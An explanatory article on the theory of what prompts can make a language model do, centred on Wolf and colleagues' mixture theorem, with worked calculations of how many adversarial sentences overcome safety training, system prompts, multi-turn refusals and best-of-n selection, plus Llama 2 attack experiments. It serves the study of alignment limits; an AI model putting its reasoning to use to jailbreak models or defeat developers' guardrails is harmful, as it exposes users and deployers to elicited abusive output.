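# Which language model behaviors a prompt can reach: the theory and its limits

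## What does it mean for a prompt to reach a behavior?

Prompting means changing what a language model produces by changing the text that comes before its output. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, stay the same. A company that runs a chatbot puts instructions before every conversation and the user adds a question, so the same model can translate for one customer and tutor the next.

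Since 2023, computer scientists have tried to prove how far a prompt can steer a model's behavior. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argued that a long enough prompt can bring back behavior that safety training has made rare. Some researchers used control theory, the branch of engineering that studies which states an operator can steer a machine into. Others treated the prompt as a program and the model as the computer that runs it.

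Two results that seem to conflict are compatible because their settings differ, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer (the standard design for language models) can compute every computable function, given the right text prompt for each. Yu and colleagues proved that no single transformer can solve every task if the length of its text prompts has to stay within a polynomial of the length of the answers. The settings differ mainly in what counts as success and in whether the model or the task is chosen first.

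### How a transformer continues a text

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In the first step, called embedding, the model uses a lookup table to replace each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ at every position $j$ by $W_K$ and $W_V$ to get a key and a value. Position $i$ then gives position $j$ the weight

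$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left((W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)/\sqrt{k}\right)}{\sum_r \exp\left((W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_r)/\sqrt{k}\right)},$$

where $k$ is the length of a key. In a chatbot the sum runs over position $i$ and those before it. The output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij}W_Vx_j$. A small network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer repeats the process. The matrices are part of the weights, so a prompt cannot touch them. What a prompt does is add positions, with keys and values of their own, for later positions to draw on.

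The fraction above is a softmax. It turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. A second softmax sits at the very end, where the model computes one score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$P(v\mid\text{context})=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every token has a probability above zero in every context. This property is called full support.

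A decoder picks one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This goes on until a stop token comes up or the text fills the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. The decoder can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead. Between the two lies a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax; as it falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Truncated sampling sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before the draw, and so gives up full support. Under plain sampling, the probability of a whole output $y_1\dots y_n$ after a context $c$ is a product with one factor per token:

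$$P(y_1\dots y_n\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid c,\,y_1\dots y_{t-1}).$$

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) note in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a transformer has no separation between the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and the reply so far. They form one sequence, and nothing in the architecture marks where the prompt ends.

### Text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

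A text prompt, usually called a hard prompt in papers, is a sequence of vocabulary tokens placed before the rest of the input. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, there are $V^n$ text prompts of length $n$. This number is enormous but finite, and the prompts are discrete, with no continuous path between them.

A soft prompt replaces the token embeddings a model would normally look up with freely chosen vectors, which need not correspond to any text. Because these vectors vary continuously, the gradient methods used to train networks can also adjust them, which is usually called "prompt tuning". Prefix tuning sets the prefix's vectors inside every attention layer, whereas an ordinary prompt's vectors there are computed by the layers below. The terms are used loosely, and *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) classifies a method with trainable vectors in every layer as a soft prompt method. Unlike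 all of these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

Petrov and colleagues rank the three kinds of prompt by generality. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, since one can feed in the embeddings of its tokens, and every soft prompt is also a prefix, since one can copy in the values each layer would have computed for it. Neither statement holds in reverse. So a proof that no soft prompt can produce a behavior also applies to text prompts, but a proof that some soft prompt can produce it does not show that a text prompt can, and most chatbot users can enter only text.

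In practice, soft prompts can produce more distinct outputs than token prompts of the same length. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single soft-prompt vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, and that search was not exhaustive.

### Four meanings of "reach"

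Imagine a model whose whole vocabulary is A, B and C. It takes one prompt token and one question token, and outputs one answer token. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the scores ignore the question and depend only on the prompt. For the answers A, B and C in that order, the scores are 2, 1, 0 under prompt A; 1, 2, 0 under prompt B; and 2, 0, 1 under prompt C. The softmax gives these probabilities:

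| Prompt | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

Suppose someone wants a language model to produce an output C, perhaps an insult that the developer has tried to train away. Can a prompt reach C?

If "reach" means giving an output a probability above zero, every prompt reaches every output, because full support guarantees that any string has some probability in any context. The choice of prompt then makes no difference to what can be reached. Such an output may also be too rare to see in practice. If the model wrote ten tokens with the same odds each time, ten Cs in a row would have a probability of about 3.5 in 100 billion under prompt A. The theorem that Wolf and colleagues proved makes a stronger assumption, that the model's distribution contains a whole component that produces bad behavior.

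Under greedy decoding, the three prompts give A, B and A, and C never appears. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses this sense of reachability. Its reachable set contains all outputs that some allowed prompt can produce from a given starting text, with greedy decoding giving each prompt one definite output. The paper rules out writing the desired output directly into the sequence. For the three-token model, the reachable set is {A, B}. Prompt C nearly triples the probability of C, but another token is still more likely, so C is not in the set.

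Wolf and colleagues instead assume a function that scores every output from −1, very bad, to +1, very good. They measure a prompted model by its average score, with each output weighted by its probability. They call a model "prompt-misalignable" to a level $\gamma$ below zero if, for every positive $\epsilon$, some prompt pushes the average below $\gamma+\epsilon$. If C scores −1 and the other two tokens score +1, the average is $1-2P(C)$. This is 0.82 under prompts A and B and 0.51 under prompt C, and no prompt brings it below zero.

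The average score and the greedy output can disagree in either direction. Suppose another model gave C a probability of 0.4 and A and B 0.3 each. Its greedy output would be the insult, but its average score would be a mildly good 0.2. If A instead had probability 0.4, and B and C were both insults with probability 0.3 each, the greedy output would be the harmless A, but the average would be −0.2. A result about one measure therefore doesn't by itself establish a result about the other.

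The most demanding sense treats a behavior as a mapping from questions to answers, and asks for one prompt that makes the model answer every question in a class correctly. The three-token model fails at the task of repeating the question under every prompt, because its greedy answer never depends on the question. Better scores could make it succeed at this task, but no set of scores would make every task possible. There are $3^3=27$ ways to assign an answer to each of the three questions, and only three one-token prompts, so greedy decoding can produce at most three of the 27 mappings. Petrov and colleagues do the same count for a vocabulary of any size $V$, which has $V$ one-token prompts and $V^V$ mappings. They also build a transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector can select any of those mappings.

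"Correctly" can mean several things. Qiu and colleagues require the exact answer on every input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, allow a small error, with the same limit for every input. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, limit the average error over inputs, so the error on a few inputs can still be large. Yu and colleagues average the negative logarithm of the probability of each right answer over a finite list of questions. For a single question with the answer C, the lowest value the three-token model can reach is about 1.41, the negative natural logarithm of 0.245.

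### Which comes first, the model or the task?

Suppose we want the three-token model to answer A to question A, B to question B and A to question C. If each question can have its own prompt, prompt B works for the second question and prompt A works for the others, but no single prompt works for all three. "For every question there is a prompt" is a much weaker statement than "there is a prompt that works for every question". The weaker statement is nearly worthless, because a prompt written for a known question can simply contain the answer. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues make the prompt depend on the function but not on the input.

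The same care applies to the model. These three claims sound alike:

- For every function there is a model and a prompt that compute it.
- There is one model that some prompt fits to each function.
- This deployed model has such a prompt for each function.

The first claim doesn't depend on the prompt, because one can build a network for the function and leave the prompt empty. Classical universal approximation theorems have this form because the network's size and weights may both depend on the target function, as Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) note in *Fixed Universal Transformers*.

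Universality for prompts means that one model works for all the functions, so the prompt has to specify the task. The choice of model can still depend on what its builder knows in advance. In the theorem by Wang and colleagues, the transformer is chosen only after fixing the error tolerance and a bound on how steeply the functions may vary, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) makes explicit. A tighter tolerance may therefore require a different model. Such an ordering can matter a lot. Yu and colleagues show that if the builder knows the questions and a maximum answer length, then under mild conditions there is a transformer that text prompts can fit to every set of answers. Without a maximum length, there are some sets of questions for which no transformer can do this.

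None of this settles the claim about a deployed model, because the "one model" said to exist may be one that nobody would ever train. Petrov and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that their "pretrained" transformers are "constructed rather than trained". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says it is unclear whether ordinary training on typical data produces universality.

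Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) replace the hand-built weights with random ones and prove a soft-prompt result for a one-layer transformer. The result holds with probability one, so it covers almost every randomly drawn model instead of only showing that a suitable model exists. Trained weights, however, are not a random draw. Liu and colleagues have a similar result for random weights, but they vary the embedding table for the whole input, which is more than a prompt can change.

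The other approach is to test a released model. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) reports a single system prompt under which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, with greedy decoding, correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a simple machine that can run any program. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) does the same for a Llama-4 model and a machine with 1,857 rules. These claims are about particular models in actual use, but they rely on an outer loop that slides the context window along a text of unlimited length.

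A prompt can also fail to produce a desired behavior in a trained model. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a network trained to predict flips of coins with any bias. Soft prompts improved its predictions on new targets, but could not make it predict optimally when the coin had one of only two possible biases.

The main families of results line up like this:

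| Results | What counts as reaching | Prompt | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture theorem: Wolf and colleagues | Average score passes a threshold | Text, of any length | Any model whose distribution contains a suitable bad component |
| Reachable sets: Bhargava and colleagues | Greedy output | Text, up to a set length | Released models, tested by search |
| Function approximation: Wang and colleagues, Petrov and colleagues, Hsu and Lai | Nearly right answers, for every function in a class | Soft prompt or prefix | Built by hand, or random |
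| Prompts as programs: Qiu and colleagues | Exact answer on every input | Text, of any finite length | Built by hand |
| Simulated machines: Schuurmans and colleagues, Lewandowski and colleagues | Right greedy output for every rule | One system prompt in text | Released models |
| Limits of text prompts: Yu and colleagues | Low average loss on a finite list of questions | Text, of polynomial length | Any transformer with fixed weights |

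## Can a long enough prompt bring out any behavior a model sometimes shows?

Wolf and colleagues answer yes for any behavior with a probability above zero, but only "within the limits of this framework". Other work that cites the result tends to leave out the limits. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper on a testing platform for groups of AI agents, credits them with a proof that prompts of bounded length can elicit any behavior with positive probability in the base model. Without the limits, that statement is false. For example, a model could insult its users in one sentence out of a thousand, at exactly that rate whatever the prompt. The theorem requires a whole component that behaves badly, because a prompt works by giving evidence about which component the text comes from.

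### The model as a mixture

The framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, is built on the average score described earlier. With $B(s')$ for the score of an output $s'$, the average after a prompt $s$ is

$$B_P(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s)}\left[B(s')\right].$$

An output here is a single sentence, so a model that produced one abusive sentence and then apologized for it would count as misaligned. Wolf and colleagues note that one could score paragraphs instead, which would change the values of all the constants below.

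They then assume that the model's distribution over whole texts is a weighted sum of two others:

$$P(s_1\dots s_n)=\alpha P_-(s_1\dots s_n)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s_1\dots s_n),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

Here $P_-$ is the ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is the well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The motivation is that a model's training data comes from many sources, some toxic and some polite, which one can sort into two groups.

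It matters that the equation concerns whole texts. It is as if someone picked between two writers, choosing an abusive one with probability $\alpha$ and a polite one otherwise, and whoever was picked wrote the entire text. After a few sentences, a reader can make a good guess at who is writing, and so can predict the next sentence better.

The mixture is useful under two conditions. The first is that the abusive writer stays abusive, meaning that the average score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. The basic theorem needs less, because its proof applies the condition only to prompts that $P_-$ could itself have produced. The theorem would therefore still cover a writer who stops being abusive when someone objects, as long as the prompt contains no objection.

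The writers also have to remain distinguishable. Wolf and colleagues measure this with the KL divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities two distributions give to text drawn from the first. They call $P_-$ "$\beta$-distinguishable" from $P_+$ if, for every $n\ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1\dots s_{n+1}\sim P_-}\left[\log\frac{P_-(s_{n+1}\mid s_1\dots s_n)}{P_+(s_{n+1}\mid s_1\dots s_n)}\right]>\beta.$$

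So $\beta$ is a lower bound on how much evidence each new sentence provides that the text comes from $P_-$ rather than $P_+$, however much text came before it. With natural logarithms, $\beta=5$ means that a typical sentence from the abusive writer is at least $e^5\approx148$ times as probable under $P_-$ as under $P_+$.

### How the evidence adds up

Given these conditions, the theorem of Wolf and colleagues states that for any $\epsilon>0$ some text prompt pushes the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

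$$|s|=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

The derivation takes four steps. The first is to see what a prompt does to the mixture. Dividing the probability of prompt plus continuation by the probability of the prompt alone gives

$$P(s'\mid s)=w(s)\,P_-(s'\mid s)+\bigl(1-w(s)\bigr)\,P_+(s'\mid s),$$

$$\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

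The prompted model is still a mixture of the same two components, but the prompt changes the weight of $P_-$ from $\alpha$ to $w(s)$. The second line is Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds on the ill-behaved component after the prompt are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the prompt's probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$.

Next, take logarithms. The probability of a text is a product over its sentences, so the log of the ratio is a sum with one term per sentence:

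$$\log\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)}=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_-(s_i\mid s_1\dots s_{i-1})}{P_+(s_i\mid s_1\dots s_{i-1})}.$$

If we draw the prompt from $P_-$, the distinguishability condition implies that each term in the sum is above $\beta$ on average, so the whole sum is above $\beta n$ on average. At least one text of $n$ sentences must therefore have a sum above $\beta n$, and we can use that text as the prompt.

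What remains is to turn odds into scores. The model's average score is $w(s)$ times that of $P_-$ plus $1-w(s)$ times that of $P_+$. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the model's average can exceed that of $P_-$ by at most $2(1-w(s))$. For the chosen prompt, $1-w(s)$ is at most $e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$, which gives

$$B_P(s)\le\gamma+\frac{2}{\alpha}e^{-\beta n}.$$

Setting the last term equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula, with $\log 2$ where Wolf and colleagues have $\log 4$. Their proof is slightly looser, which adds about a seventh of a sentence to $n$ at $\beta=5$.

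The argument comes from research on in-context learning, in which examples in a model's input change its predictions without changing its weights. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, assumed that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks and proved that a moderate number of examples in the prompt is enough to identify the task. Their proof requires successive examples to be nearly independent within each task, a condition Wolf and colleagues relax. They concluded that in-context learning in this setting is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Similarly, a prompt that brings out misbehavior in the theorem only selects a way of writing that the model already had.

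### Worked prompt lengths

Suppose $\log(1/\alpha)=20$, so the ill-behaved component has a weight of about one in 485 million. Suppose also that each sentence of the prompt adds exactly 5 to the log odds, and that everything from $P_-$ scores −1 and everything from $P_+$ scores +1.

| Sentences in the prompt | Log odds on the ill-behaved component | Its weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0.000000002 | 1.000 |
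| 1 | −15 | 0.0000003 | 1.000 |
| 2 | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 | −0.987 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.99995 | −0.9999 |

The odds improve at a steady rate, but the score barely changes over the first three sentences and then collapses over the next two. A tester who used prompts of up to three sentences would see almost nothing wrong with this model. The tipping point is at $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences, which is four here.

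With $\epsilon=0.01$ the target score is −0.99, and the formula gives $(20+4.6+1.4)/5\approx5.2$ sentences, which rounds up to six, as in the table. At $\beta=20$ the length drops to 1.3 sentences. The values used here for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and $\beta$ fall within the ranges suggested by Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama models, which were 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$.

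Making the ill-behaved component rarer does surprisingly little to protect the model. Raising $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 20 to 40 makes that component another 485 million times rarer, but at $\beta=5$ the guaranteed prompt length rises only from 5.2 to 9.2 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component, so the number of sentences needed grows with the logarithm of its rarity. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a cap on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but the same formula shows that it would be hard to rely on one. To push the guaranteed length past 1,000 sentences at $\beta=5$, training would have to reduce $\alpha$ to about one in $10^{2169}$.

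So far the theorem promises only that one suitable prompt exists. Wolf and colleagues also show that most long prompts drawn from $P_-$ work, if the log ratio does not vary too much. They call the components "$\sigma$-similar" when the variance of the log ratio over $n$ sentences is below $n\sigma^2$. The average gain then grows in proportion to $n$, while its typical spread grows only with $\sqrt n$, so a long prompt is unlikely to fall far short. A random prompt from $P_-$ succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if its length exceeds both

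$$\frac{2}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{4\sigma^2}{\beta^2\delta}.$$

For $\log(1/\alpha)=20$, $\beta=20$, $\sigma^2=50$ and a failure rate of one in ten, the second condition is stricter and requires five sentences. But drawing such a prompt requires access to $P_-$, which nobody can extract from a real model, so an attacker has to search for a prompt or use a stand-in for $P_-$.

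### Where the premises do the work

Wolf and colleagues correctly say that one can always write a language model as a mixture, but the theorem needs much more than that. The model from the start of the section makes each sentence an insult with probability 0.001 and ignores everything before it. If insults score −1 and all other sentences +1, an ill-behaved component with a negative average would have to produce an insult more than half the time after every text. It would then give ten insults in a row a probability above $1/1024$, and a mixture containing it with weight $\alpha$ would give them more than $\alpha/1024$. But the actual model gives ten insults in a row a probability of $10^{-30}$, so $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-27}$. For twenty insults, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-54}$. Longer runs eventually rule out every positive weight, so the theorem does not apply, although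 every insult has a positive probability in every context.

The two cases differ in how misbehavior clusters. One abusive sentence makes another far more likely to follow in the mixture, but doesn't change the chance of another in the counterexample. Measuring a model's overall rate of bad sentences is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

The constant floor $\beta$ is also a strong premise, because it means that the hundredth abusive sentence is as informative as the first. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which models how examples in a prompt shift a language model between personas, instead assumes that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, to match the power laws seen in other studies. Wolf and colleagues have a version of their theorem for this case, in which the divergence after a prompt of $|s|$ sentences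 can fall as low as $\beta/|s|^{\eta}$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The total after $n$ sentences is then about $\beta n^{1-\eta}$, which still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still exists, though it can be much longer. With $\eta=1/2$, the sufficient length is the square of the old one, which gives 27 sentences instead of 5.2 in the example above, and 85 instead of 9.2 for the rarer behavior. If the gains shrank faster than $1/n$, their sum would stay finite and there might be no suitable prompt of any length.

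A floor is also hard to come by when there are many components instead of two. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, study this more general picture, in which a model's predictions average over a whole range of components $k$. If $\mu(k;z)$ is the expected score of component $k$ after the prompt $z$, the model's expected score is

$$J(z)=\int\mu(k;z)\,\Pi(dk\mid z),$$

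where $\Pi(\cdot\mid z)$ gives each component's probability in light of the prompt. The two-component average is the simplest case. The equation is exact only for an idealized transformer, trained without error on unlimited data from such a process.

Suppose each training sequence consists of flips of a single coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After a prompt of $n$ heads, the ideal prediction gives another head a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so reaching 99% takes 98 heads. Progress is slow because a coin that lands heads 98% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that does so 99% of the time. Longer prompts still help, but the gap between the predicted probability and 1 shrinks like $1/n$, not exponentially.

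### System prompts, conversations and picking the best reply

A developer's system prompt is also evidence, but for the well-behaved component $P_+$. Wolf and colleagues model the system prompt as a text $s_0$ drawn from $P_+$ and ask how much text the user must add to overcome it.

This takes further assumptions. The floor $\beta$ must hold after any prefix that ends in a badly behaved sentence. Text from $P_+$ may count against $P_-$ by less than $\beta'$ per sentence on average, with the variance limit $\sigma^2$ from before. And every badly behaved sentence must be more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of system prompt, a sufficient length is

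$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right)+\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0|+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}}+1.$$

The first term is the length that suffices without a system prompt. The second offsets the effect of each system prompt sentence on the odds. The square root allows for an unusually effective system prompt, and the 1 is a single bad sentence that makes the two components distinguishable again. In one experiment, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta=20$, $\beta'=30$ and $\sigma^2=50$. With those values, $\log(1/\alpha)=20$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, a system prompt of ten sentences raises the sufficient length from 1.3 sentences to about 21.

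The theorem gives a length that is enough for the attacker's prompt, but it doesn't show that the prompt has to be that long. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prompt "must be linear" in the length of the system prompt, though they say in an appendix that shorter prompts may exist. The floor $\beta$ is an average, and a single sentence that the polite writer would almost never produce can move the odds by far more than $\beta$. A longer system prompt therefore raises the length at which the attack is guaranteed to work, but it doesn't guarantee the developer that shorter attacks will fail.

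In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the context. If a user opens with a blunt request for a racist statement, an aligned model will probably refuse. The refusal is polite text, so it shifts the odds back towards $P_+$ and makes the next refusal more likely. Over $m$ rounds with replies $a_1,\dots,a_m$, a sufficient total length for the user's messages is

$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|a_i|+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{m|a_i|}{\delta}}\right)+m.$$

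Each reply works like a small system prompt that the user has to outweigh. With the same values as before and three replies of two sentences each, the user needs between 21 and 22 sentences in total, or about seven per message. This assumes that every reply comes from the well-behaved component. Once the odds favor $P_-$, replies start to come from it and add to the effect of the user's messages, so later messages may need fewer sentences.

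A developer can also use best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model produces $N$ replies and the user sees only the one that a scoring function rates highest. The attack then succeeds only if all $N$ replies come from $P_-$, which has probability $w(s)^N$. In the table above, five sentences gave the ill-behaved component a weight of 0.993. With 100 replies, the chance that all are bad is about 51%. One more sentence raises it to 99.5%. Wolf and colleagues find that selection adds $(\log N)/\beta$ to the sufficient length. At $\beta=5$, this adds 0.9 sentences for 100 replies and 2.8 for a million.

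That formula needs an unstated assumption. The proof treats the selected reply as an ordinary draw from $P_-$ whenever all $N$ replies come from there, but selection picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose $P_-$ scores −1 nine times out of ten and +1 otherwise, after any prompt. Its average is −0.8, which satisfies the conditions of the basic theorem. But at least one of 100 such replies will almost certainly score +1, since the chance that all 100 are bad is about one in 38,000. The selected reply is therefore almost certainly good, however long the attacker's prompt is. The logarithmic formula holds if everything from $P_-$ is equally bad, as in the table. If the ill-behaved component sometimes produces good replies, best-of-$n$ selection with an accurate scoring function is a much stronger defense than the theorem implies.

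Wolf and colleagues expect their prompts to also work with greedy decoding and truncated sampling, which do not select for good behavior, because the whole distribution converges to $P_-$. Truncation can still remove some of the outputs $P_-$ would have produced.

### Training that makes a behavior rare

The theorem holds regardless of how $\alpha$ came to be small. It applies to a safety-trained model as well as one fresh from pretraining, provided that some of the ill-behaved component is left. Wolf and colleagues present it as a limit on alignment because, if training makes a behavior less likely without removing it, a suitable prompt can still bring it out.

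Much of today's safety training may make harmful outputs less likely while leaving them possible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call such alignment "support-preserving" in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They argue that many common methods, such as training on human preferences, mostly shift probability between outputs and leave the model's internal concepts in place. Such a shift, however large, cannot eliminate the harmful outputs.

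Suppose training reduces the weight $\alpha$ of the ill-behaved component from one in a hundred to one in 485 million. Then $\log(1/\alpha)$ rises from 4.6 to 20. By the mixture theorem, at $\beta=5$, the prompt length sufficient for an attacker to succeed grows by about three sentences.

Training may even shorten the sufficient length if it also raises $\beta$. A model that has learned to strongly avoid abuse gives abusive sentences a very low probability when it behaves well, so each such sentence becomes stronger evidence for the ill-behaved component. Suppose training raises $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 5 to 30 and $\beta$ from 2 to 10. The ill-behaved component is now 72 billion times rarer, but the sufficient length has dropped from 5.5 sentences to 3.6. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer,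 has this effect. Their evidence is a comparison of one pretrained model with its chat version on two behaviors.

Still, a model can leave every bad output possible without containing a persistent bad component. In exact arithmetic, a standard transformer gives every output a nonzero probability, and this remains true after any alignment training, however well it works. Training could leave each insult possible as an isolated slip while teaching the model to answer a page of insults politely. The probability of a run of insults would then fall with its length much faster than any persistent component allows, as it does in the model that insults at a fixed rate. For such a model $\alpha$ is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that an attacker can bring out the behavior with a prompt.

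## Do real models behave like the mixtures the theorem assumes?

A model can give every string a positive probability and still be out of any prompt's reach. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a next-token distribution $Q$ that responds to its context in any way one likes, but never starts a certain target string. At each step, add a fixed noise of 0.01, spread evenly over the vocabulary:

$$P(v\mid c)=0.99\,Q(v\mid c)+\frac{0.01}{100{,}000}.$$

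Every token now has a probability of at least $10^{-7}$ in every context, so the model has full support. But $Q$ contributes nothing to the target's first token, so that token has a probability of exactly $10^{-7}$ after every prompt. No prompt can therefore raise the probability of the whole target above $10^{-7}$.

The premise of a persistent ill-behaved component fails, as it does for the model that insults its users at a fixed rate. The probability of $n$ targets in a row is at most $10^{-7n}$, which falls too fast for the mixture to give positive weight to any component that produces the target more than half the time.

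The model chooses between noise and $Q$ afresh at every token, so noise in the prompt is no evidence of noise to come, even though the formula looks like a mixture with a 1% noise component. Suppose instead that the model chose only once, writing the whole text as noise with probability 0.01 and as $Q$ otherwise. A prompt of gibberish would then raise the weight of the noise component from 0.01 to nearly 1, and the probability of the target's first token from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$. More gibberish would raise that probability no further, because pure noise almost never produces the target either. This second model has a component that persists and is easy to distinguish, but the component is not ill-behaved in the sense the theorem requires.

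### Why some split always exists

Wolf and colleagues sort a model's training sources into a worse group and a better one. This guarantees only that the worse group scores no higher than the model as a whole. If the model averages 0.99, the worse group might average 0.8, but the theorem requires a negative average. The sources also come from pretraining, and they may not remain separate components after later safety training.

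We can even construct a component that starts as badly as we like. Suppose we divide the texts a model could write by whether their first sentence is an insult, and let $P_-$ be the model restricted to those that begin with one. Its weight $\alpha$ is the probability of an opening insult, and its first sentence is always bad. But after that sentence, $P_-$ continues exactly as the original model would. If the original model apologizes after an insult, so does $P_-$. This split exists for every model with a nonzero chance of opening with an insult, and it doesn't show what a longer prompt would do.

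As evidence for a more substantial split, Wolf and colleagues looked at the internal vectors that two LLaMA models computed for good and bad statements. Simple classifiers separated the two kinds with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviors. But a model that reliably refuses to be abusive also has to distinguish abuse from politeness, so we would expect the same separation in a model with no abusive component.

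### The tests on Llama 2

In 2023, Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. To approximate $P_-$, they fine-tuned the chat model on statements that express a bad behavior, such as a disagreeable personality. They used the original chat model as $P_+$.

They sampled prompts of increasing length from the stand-in and measured how far the two models' next words diverged. For disagreeableness, the divergence stayed above about 20, so they took that as their estimate of $\beta$. For hostility to immigration, the estimate was roughly half that.

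A second experiment used such prompts as attacks. After each sentence in each of ten prompts, the researchers collected 32 replies from the chat model and graded by hand whether the first sentence of each reply was good or bad. The replies turned bad after about three sentences of the prompt, and the model's default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The divergence between the stand-in and the chat model also fell towards zero. A line fitted to this decline gave $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta=3$, which matches the number of sentences it took for the replies to turn bad.

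The pretrained Llama 2 13B shifted to bad replies more smoothly than the chat model, giving some after a single sentence. Its fitted $\beta$ was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value in the same kind of fit. This comparison is the basis for the conjecture that safety training raises $\beta$.

The formatting of the prompts complicates these results. In the first experiment, line breaks separated the bad statements, and the chat model stayed polite, as it had to in order to serve as $P_+$. In the attack, the separators were the markers that Llama's chat format puts around a user's message, and the attack succeeded. If the theorem's mechanism alone explained these results, the bad statements should have worked with either separator. The comparison with the pretrained model has the same problem, because that model's prompts used line breaks.

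A stand-in also cannot show that the original model contains a similar component. Wolf and colleagues say that the stand-in should resemble the true component if the model's original training data resembled the fine-tuning data. But fine-tuning can create a new way of writing as well as strengthen an existing one, and it can easily produce a badly behaved copy of a model whether or not the original is a mixture.

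The mixture equation does allow a partial check. If $P_-$ has weight $\alpha$ in the model $P$, then $P$ gives every text at least $\alpha$ times the probability that $P_-$ gives it. Hence

$$\log\frac{P_-(s_1\dots s_n)}{P(s_1\dots s_n)}\le\log\frac1\alpha$$

for texts of any length. On text drawn from $P_-$, the divergences at successive sentences therefore add up to at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. A true component can disagree with the whole model only for so long.

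If we treat the chat model as $P$, a divergence of 20 per sentence between it and the first stand-in, sustained for ten sentences, would put the stand-in's weight $\alpha$ below $e^{-200}$. The stand-in would then be at most a negligible part of the chat model.

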